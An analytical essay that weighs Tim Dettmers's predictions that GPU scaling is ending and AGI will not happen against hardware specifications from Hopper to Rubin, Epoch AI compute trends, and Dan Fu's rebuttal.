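Huang and colleagues, writing on Nvidia's research site, report a speed of 1.9 times FP8 for pretraining the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They specify identical hardware for their inference comparison but not for this one, so a newer chip may explain part of the gain. Blackwell's GB200 version multiplies 4-bit numbers twice as fast as 8-bit ones and four times as fast as 16-bit ones. By a rough calculation, a job on that chip with 85% of the work in 4 bits and 15% in 16 bits runs about 1.4 times as fast as it would entirely in 8 bits. If the sensitive 15% runs in 8 bits instead, the gain is about 1.7 times, and reaching the full factor of two would require running those layers in 4 bits too.

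### Storing weights in four bits is easier

DeepSeek-V4, often mentioned as another example of 4-bit training, uses 4-bit numbers only in post-training, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights in the model's expert layers, which hold most of its parameters. During post-training, these weights are rounded to 4 bits, then converted to 8 bits for the multiplication. The model learns to work with rounded weights, so DeepSeek can later store and serve it in 4 bits with little loss. But the multiplication during training runs no faster than in ordinary 8-bit training.

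Huang and colleagues say that DeepSeek-V4 uses NVFP4, but DeepSeek's own report, probably the more reliable source, lists MXFP4. OpenAI also used MXFP4 for its gpt-oss models, which lets the 120-billion-parameter version fit on one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

All this fits what Dettmers told Lambert about 4-bit inference. He was too pessimistic about 4-bit training, since Nvidia has pretrained models of competitive quality that way. He underestimated how much better formats and selective use of high precision could help. There is still a ceiling, though, because precision can be halved only so many times, and the field has now used one more of the few halvings that remained.

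### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin at equal precision

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is now shipping, so Blackwell was not the last. Whether Dettmers was right in substance depends on how much better Rubin is. Chip makers' headline figures are little help because each generation's figure tends to use fewer bits per number than the one before, so the table compares the generations at the same precision. All speeds are theoretical peaks per second, and a petaflop (PFLOP) is a million billion calculations.

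| Per GPU | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, PFLOPS | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 8-bit speed, PFLOPS | 2 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit training speed, PFLOPS | none | 10 | 35 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 3.4 | 8 | 19.2 |
| Maximum power, kW | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8–2.3 |
| 16-bit PFLOPS per kW | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7–2.2 |
| 8-bit PFLOPS per kW | 2.9 | 4.2 | 7.6–9.7 |

The Rubin speeds are from Nvidia's specifications. Tom's Hardware reports that Rubin trains in NVFP4 at 3.5 times Blackwell's speed, which puts Blackwell at 10 PFLOPS. Rubin's power draw is the least certain number because it comes from a weak source, AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*. It is at least plausible, since Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kW per GPU including its share of the other equipment.

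Dettmers's forecast looks very good at 16 bits, where computation per watt rose by about half from Hopper to Blackwell and then hardly changed, or even fell, with Rubin. He was wrong at 8 and 4 bits, where Rubin does roughly twice as much computation per watt as Blackwell. Nvidia has given much more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. On Blackwell, 4-bit calculations run four times as fast as 16-bit ones, in proportion to the reduction in bits, but on Rubin they run almost nine times as fast. Speed can therefore keep improving after memory savings reach their limit, which Dettmers seems to overlook.

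The evidence for his claim about density is weaker. A Blackwell GPU joins two large pieces of silicon where Hopper has one, and at 16 bits each piece is only about 25% faster than Hopper's, which supports him. But Rubin also has two pieces, and each is 60% faster than Blackwell's. Memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can answer, has more than doubled in each generation, and this helps at any precision.

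Cost is harder to judge because what large buyers pay is mostly private. For 16-bit work, Rubin is better value than Blackwell only if it costs less than 1.6 times as much. For 8-bit work, the limit is 3.5 times. Nvidia says Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train a large model and produces tokens at a tenth of the cost. The training figure is a projection, and the token cost is for one model in a fast interactive setting that Nvidia chose.

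Nvidia also advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt. Peak 4-bit speed per watt rose far less, so if the figure is roughly right, most of the gain comes from memory, networking and software. Dettmers had told Lambert to expect progress to shift toward those areas. His forecast therefore holds up only in the narrow sense that general-purpose 16-bit computing per watt has nearly stopped improving. In his essay a year later, he goes further and says GPUs peaked in 2018.

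### More chips and better chips

The world's AI computing power would keep growing even if chip design stopped advancing, because companies could buy more of the same chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been moving between chip generations as Nvidia's Rubin arrived.

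This estimate combines the number of chips with the power of each one. A November estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives separate figures for TPUs, the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000 chips, and their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 21% more powerful (2 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.21). Most of the growth came from making more chips, but these figures cover only one company and one quarter, so the proportion may be different for the whole industry.

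Individual sites are growing faster still. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. By June 2025 it was equivalent to 300,000. Networking matters more as sites grow, because training one model across many chips requires constantly moving data between them. But adding chips takes roughly proportionate amounts of money and electricity, so this growth can't continue at the same rate for as long as growth from better chips could.

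## From the interview to the essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen"

Dettmers and Lambert never discuss in the interview whether AGI is possible. Dettmers comes closest when he says that people wrongly expect a model that reasons to have human intelligence. But he had been sceptical about AGI for at least nine years by then, and the essay he published on 10 December 2025 draws as much on his older writing as on the interview.

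### The brain estimate of 2015

Dettmers (2015) compared the brain with the neural networks of the time in a long blog post. He wanted to show that a technological singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence, was unlikely this century. He estimated that the brain performs at least 10²¹ calculations a second:

86 billion × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.1 × 10²¹

The first two numbers are how many neurons the brain has and how many times each one fires per second. The first bracket covers a neuron's synapses, where it receives signals, over five time steps. The second covers the branches that hold the synapses, also over five time steps.

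The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second on a fairly realistic test, about 21 doublings short. Dettmers gave dates from 2037 to 2078 for closing the gap, depending on how fast computers improve. He favoured the later end because the speed of connections between computers took about three years to double. He also wrote that moving data to a chip's circuits already took longer than computing with it, and that chips would reach physical limits around 2025.

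In *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) says he thinks the formula is wrong to multiply synapses by branches. Most synapses aren't on any given branch, so most of those pairs need no calculation. A simulation could instead add the work for each synapse to the work for each branch. Byrnes makes a similar point about the time steps, and notes that most synapses are silent at any moment. His rough count is about 50,000 times lower. He means this only as an objection to 10²¹, and for an estimate he defers to a report by Joseph Carlsmith, whose methods mostly give between 10¹² and 10¹⁸.

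A factor of 50,000 is nearly 16 doublings. With that correction, and still at three years per doubling, Dettmers's method gives a date around 2031 instead of 2078.

A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a deeper objection, that the computation needed to simulate a brain is an upper bound on what human-level intelligence requires, because a program may get the same result with less. To show that computers can't reach human-level intelligence, Dettmers needs a lower bound. In 2015 he had tried to pre-empt this objection by calling it naive to think we can outdo an organ that evolution has optimised so thoroughly. But evolution optimised the brain to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and data centres don't have those constraints.

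### "Physically impossible" in 2020

In August 2020, users of the forum LessWrong posted their forecasts for human-level AI in *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020). Dettmers linked to his old post, said his opinion hadn't changed, and went further: "AGI will be physically impossible with classical computers." He gave several reasons:

- Nobody can build structures smaller than atoms, and printing errors become more likely as structures shrink.
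- A chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area.
- Signals can't travel faster than light, and larger on-chip memories are slower.
- Beyond a certain size, adding machines to a cluster makes it slower, because they spend too long communicating.

He expected the industry to hit these limits within a couple of years. He thought another hundredfold gain in capability was realistic and anything beyond that was wishful thinking, though networks designed to spread better over many machines might add a further factor of 10 to 100. He saw quantum computers, with a peak in 2035–2037, as the only way past these limits, and thought AGI would never come if they failed.

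All this depended on Dettmers's demanding definition of AGI, which required a system to make no "silly" mistakes and to respond reasonably to any problem, as a competent person would. He wasn't an outlier under a looser definition, closer to what many people mean, in which an AGI only has to solve problems better than people on average. In that case, he said, he would be "pretty much in line" with Ethan Perez, another researcher in the thread. Perez gave a 25% chance that existing techniques would scale to AGI, probably between 2024 and 2037, and spread most of the rest evenly over the century.

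Dettmers conceded even more when someone asked whether the brain proved that suitable hardware could exist. He answered that silicon as dense as a brain would overheat and that nobody could manufacture it. But he allowed that machines might reach superhuman computing power in other ways and be "superior in many aspects", though he wouldn't call the result AGI.

Another participant in the thread thought people were hugely underestimating the room to scale. Denser memory, stacked chips and optical links could all ease the communication problem, and an effort the size of the Manhattan Project might build models ten million times larger within 15 years. Light travels 1,500 km in the 5 milliseconds or so that a signal takes to pass from one neuron to the next, so a computer the size of the Moon could pass signals around as fast as a brain does. Nobody will build one, but the example shows that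 the speed of light is a weak reason to think computers can't match the brain.

A milder reply was that Dettmers was overconfident rather than wrong. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a median estimate of about 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second for the computing power AGI would need, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 4 × 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10²⁰. His supposed minimum was above that range. This criticism seems fair. Dettmers knew a lot about chips, but his conclusion also depended on how much computation intelligence requires, which nobody knew.

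### The argument of December 2025

In the essay, Dettmers drops the figure of 10²¹ and the quantum computers and argues mainly from costs. He doesn't number his steps, but they come to this:

1. **Moving data costs more than computing on it.** Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper, but data still has to travel, and Dettmers says the cost of moving it rises with the square of the distance. A processor's small and large caches use the same technology, for example, yet the large ones are slower because they are further away. He says a chip that does 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ calculations a second) would be easy to make and useless, because memory couldn't keep it supplied.
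2. **Linear progress needs exponential resources.** Each further improvement of the same size costs a multiple of the last. Dettmers says this holds for ideas as well, because most new ideas in a mature field refine old ones. His example is physics, where experiments cost billions and still haven't explained dark matter.
3. **GPUs no longer make up for this.** He says their performance per cost peaked around 2018. Since then they have gained features that can each be added only once, such as 16-bit numbers, circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers.
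4. **Scaling therefore has one or two years left.** Better ways of connecting GPUs within a rack still help, but these will also run out in 2026 or 2027.
5. **AGI has to include physical work.** Robots learn according to scaling laws much like those of language models, but data from the physical world costs too much to collect.
6. **Self-improvement meets the same limits.** A superintelligence would also need exponential resources for linear gains. It could fill gaps in what AI can do, but it couldn't set off a runaway process.

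The third premise adds a deadline to the claim that progress is slow. Suppose every step up in capability takes ten times as much computing. If chips also become ten times better value between steps, each step costs the same. But if chips stop improving, the next three steps cost 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much as the most recent one. Dettmers believes AI has just moved from the first situation to the second.

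Dettmers overstates his claim that GPUs stopped improving in 2018. At 8 and 4 bits, Nvidia's Rubin chips do roughly twice as much computation per watt as Blackwell. This measures energy efficiency, not price, but it suggests that GPUs have kept improving. His claim that each source of improvement is finite is better supported.

The essay's exact wording deserves less weight than usual, because an AI model wrote over 95% of it from Dettmers's dictation. He edited it and put his name to it, so the argument is his. But some specific claims may be less considered than they look. For example, he says without a citation that a primate's calorie intake gives its number of neurons "within 99% accuracy".

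### What he took from the interview

| Subject | Interview, 2024 | Essay, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | | |
| Sources of improvement | "We quickly run out of multipliers" | One-off features for GPUs are used up |
| Transformers | Nothing he tried at Meta beat them | Close to physically optimal |
| Usefulness | Build useful systems, not better models | Economic diffusion matters more than capability |
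| **Changed** | | |
| 4-bit precision | Questionable for training | One of the gains GPUs have already made |
| Open models | None at GPT-5 level | Small Chinese labs reach the frontier |
| **New** | | |
| Robotics | Not discussed | Data too costly, remaining tasks not worth much |
| Self-improvement | Not discussed | Can't run away |
| US and China | Praise for Chinese models only | Two opposed strategies |

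In 2024 Dettmers thought hardware was near its limit, partly because he expected that 4-bit training probably wouldn't work. By the end of 2025 he counted 4-bit numbers, a further halving of precision, among the gains already made, but he still concluded that hardware was now at its limit.

His claim about transformers also became much stronger. In the interview it was an informed hunch. He said he had looked at a colleague's plot of state-space models, a rival design that carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing all its words, and felt that the trend didn't look good, but he couldn't say why. In the essay he argues that a model has to combine nearby information and fetch distant information, and that the transformer does both in the simplest ways. This explains why the design works well, but a simple design isn't necessarily optimal, and he doesn't calculate how close to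 optimal it is.

### From slower progress to no AGI

Even if all six premises were true, the conclusion in the title wouldn't follow. A curve with diminishing returns keeps rising, and its shape doesn't show whether human ability is ten steps away or half a step. The essay gives no estimate of this distance, though Dettmers did give a number for it in 2015, however doubtful.

Instead, he offers a limit on human intelligence. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, he writes, and her gut couldn't absorb enough nutrients if brains were any bigger. "We are close to reaching the same limits for digital computation," he continues. But a limit on what one body can absorb explains why people aren't cleverer, and it doesn't apply to a machine that draws its power from the grid.

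Scaling is also still possible when it costs more. Companies have been buying so many chips that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about 2.5-fold a year, or tenfold in about two and a half years. They can't keep that up for long, as the last section explained, so Dettmers is right that scaling by spending will end. But when it ends depends on how much money and electricity people are willing to commit, and he calls the limit physical without estimating either.

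Dettmers's own comments weaken the link between scaling and progress. He praises Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, for reaching the frontier with few resources, and warns American labs that research or better software could make their data centres a liability. If small labs can reach the frontier this way, progress could continue after scaling ends. He could answer that ideas have diminishing returns too, but then the small labs would be less of a threat than he says.

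The premise about robots has a similar problem. Dettmers includes physical tasks in AGI because they make up the largest part of the economy. He then says robotics will have limited impact because factories are already automated and the remaining tasks aren't economically meaningful. His examples are sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, folding laundry and unloading his dishwasher. He doesn't mention building, nursing or plumbing, which employ many people because nobody has automated them.

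He is more persuasive on self-improvement. People who expect runaway self-improvement often overlook the factories, experiments and electricity it would need, and an AI can't speed up the testing of new memory chips just by thinking faster. But this is only an argument against a sudden explosion in ability, and an AI that improved itself slowly and at great expense could still end up better than people at most things.

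### Economic diffusion

The essay's positive message is that the spread of AI into everyday use matters more than the ability of the best model. Dettmers had given Lambert similar advice about research, saying that people should build something useful instead of trying to copy o1. He expected the AI boom to resemble the dot-com boom, growing for a few more years before 95% of the companies failed and the rest had a major impact. He also pointed out that computers took about 20 years to make businesses more productive.

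In the essay he turns this into a contrast between countries. He writes that American companies believe whoever builds the best model will win everything, while China accepts a "good enough" model, subsidises applications and watches what raises productivity. He thinks the Chinese approach will do better, particularly if models stop improving, because AI that only writes software would have a limited effect on the economy.

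He supports the contrast mostly with general impressions, such as that of an 80-year-old grandmother in China who uses AI in her daily life. The contrast is also too simple, because Moonshot and Z.ai compete hard on capability, which is why he admires them. And diffusion may not be the slow part. In Sevilla and Edelman's podcast *AI in 2040*, from the research group Epoch AI, one of the two says the spread of AI so far has been "extraordinarily fast".

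Dettmers may well be right that a cheap, widely used model does more good than a slightly better one. But that is a view about what makes a model valuable, and AGI could arrive even if he is right.

### Dan Fu's reply

The best-known reply came a week later from Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego. Fu also leads work on kernels at Together AI, a company that runs models for customers. Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's operations on a GPU. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument.

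Fu accepts that hardware has constraints but thinks AI is nowhere near them. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical peak speed. Finished models often use less than 10% when answering users. Better software, designed together with the hardware, could recover much of the rest, and 4-bit training would add to the gain.

Fu also argues that existing models are a lagging indicator of what new hardware can do. Developers trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had hardly begun to contribute. A plateau in those models, if there was one, therefore wouldn't show that the newest hardware would bring no improvement. Finally, he says AI is already useful enough to change difficult work, including his own, where models help write fast GPU kernels under a person's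 guidance.

The gain in training is easy to estimate. Raising utilization from 20% to 40% doubles the useful computing, and going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers can double it again:

(40% ÷ 20%) × (8 bits ÷ 4 bits) = 4

In practice the gain would be somewhat smaller, because the most sensitive layers have to stay at higher precision. Four times as much computing is a lot for a company that has already bought the chips, and equals about a year and a half of growth at the recent 2.5-fold annual rate. But the gain is finite, and if each step in capability takes ten times as much computing, it covers only about 60% of one step. Even perfect utilization would increase computing by at most a factor of 5, not counting the change in precision. So Fu shows that Dettmers's deadline is probably too early, but he doesn't eliminate the exponential growth in computing needs behind it.

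The two men also interpret the 20% differently. Fu sees the idle 80% as room for improvement, while Dettmers can treat it as evidence for his first premise, since circuits stand idle when memory and networks can't supply data fast enough. They disagree about how much of this waiting better software can remove. Fu has spent his career removing it, so he is a good judge of what is possible, though his employer also sells the results of that work.

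### The debate in January 2026

The investor Matt Turck (2026) hosted Dettmers and Fu on his podcast on 22 January, in an episode titled *The End of GPU Scaling?* They still disagreed about hardware, with Dettmers stressing the overhead of moving memory and Fu the unused capacity. They agreed that what matters in practice is whether AI is useful and how widely it spreads.

Fu and Dettmers also agreed about agents. Fu said agents had crossed a threshold even for writing GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss" of programming, and Dettmers urged people to use agents or be left behind. Both thought that how much agents help depends on the user. Fu compared using them to managing interns, who need clear context, tasks of a sensible size and someone who knows the field well enough to check their work.

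At the end they discussed what to watch in 2026, including small specialised models and designs beyond the classic transformer. State-space models, which had left Dettmers unconvinced in 2024, were already appearing in real systems. This suggests that his view that the transformer is close to optimal was still open to question, though not refuted.

### The deadline at the end of 2026

Dettmers has long expected computing to reach its limits. In 2015 he predicted this for 2025, in 2020 he said it would happen within a couple of years, and in 2024 he told Lambert that the next generation of GPUs would more or less be the last. In the essay he wrote "maybe one, maybe two more years", which means December 2026 or December 2027, and the first of those dates has now passed.

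Models have kept improving in the meantime. GPT-5.5 is well ahead of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's combined index. The most relevant result so far for remote work is that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds at twelve-hour tasks about half the time, which is well short of the reliability needed to replace a remote worker.

The kernels that Fu described are the most direct test of Dettmers's argument about AI research. Dettmers says a superintelligence couldn't do much for the software that runs models, because engineers have nearly perfected it. If agents already help write better kernels, AI is making AI more efficient, although people still guide the work and the gains may be small and finite, as he would expect.

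None of these results involves physical work, so they can't satisfy Dettmers's definition of AGI. His forecast would still be correct if an AI proved theorems, wrote all software and ran companies but couldn't fix a sink, although most of the people he is arguing with would say the forecast had failed.
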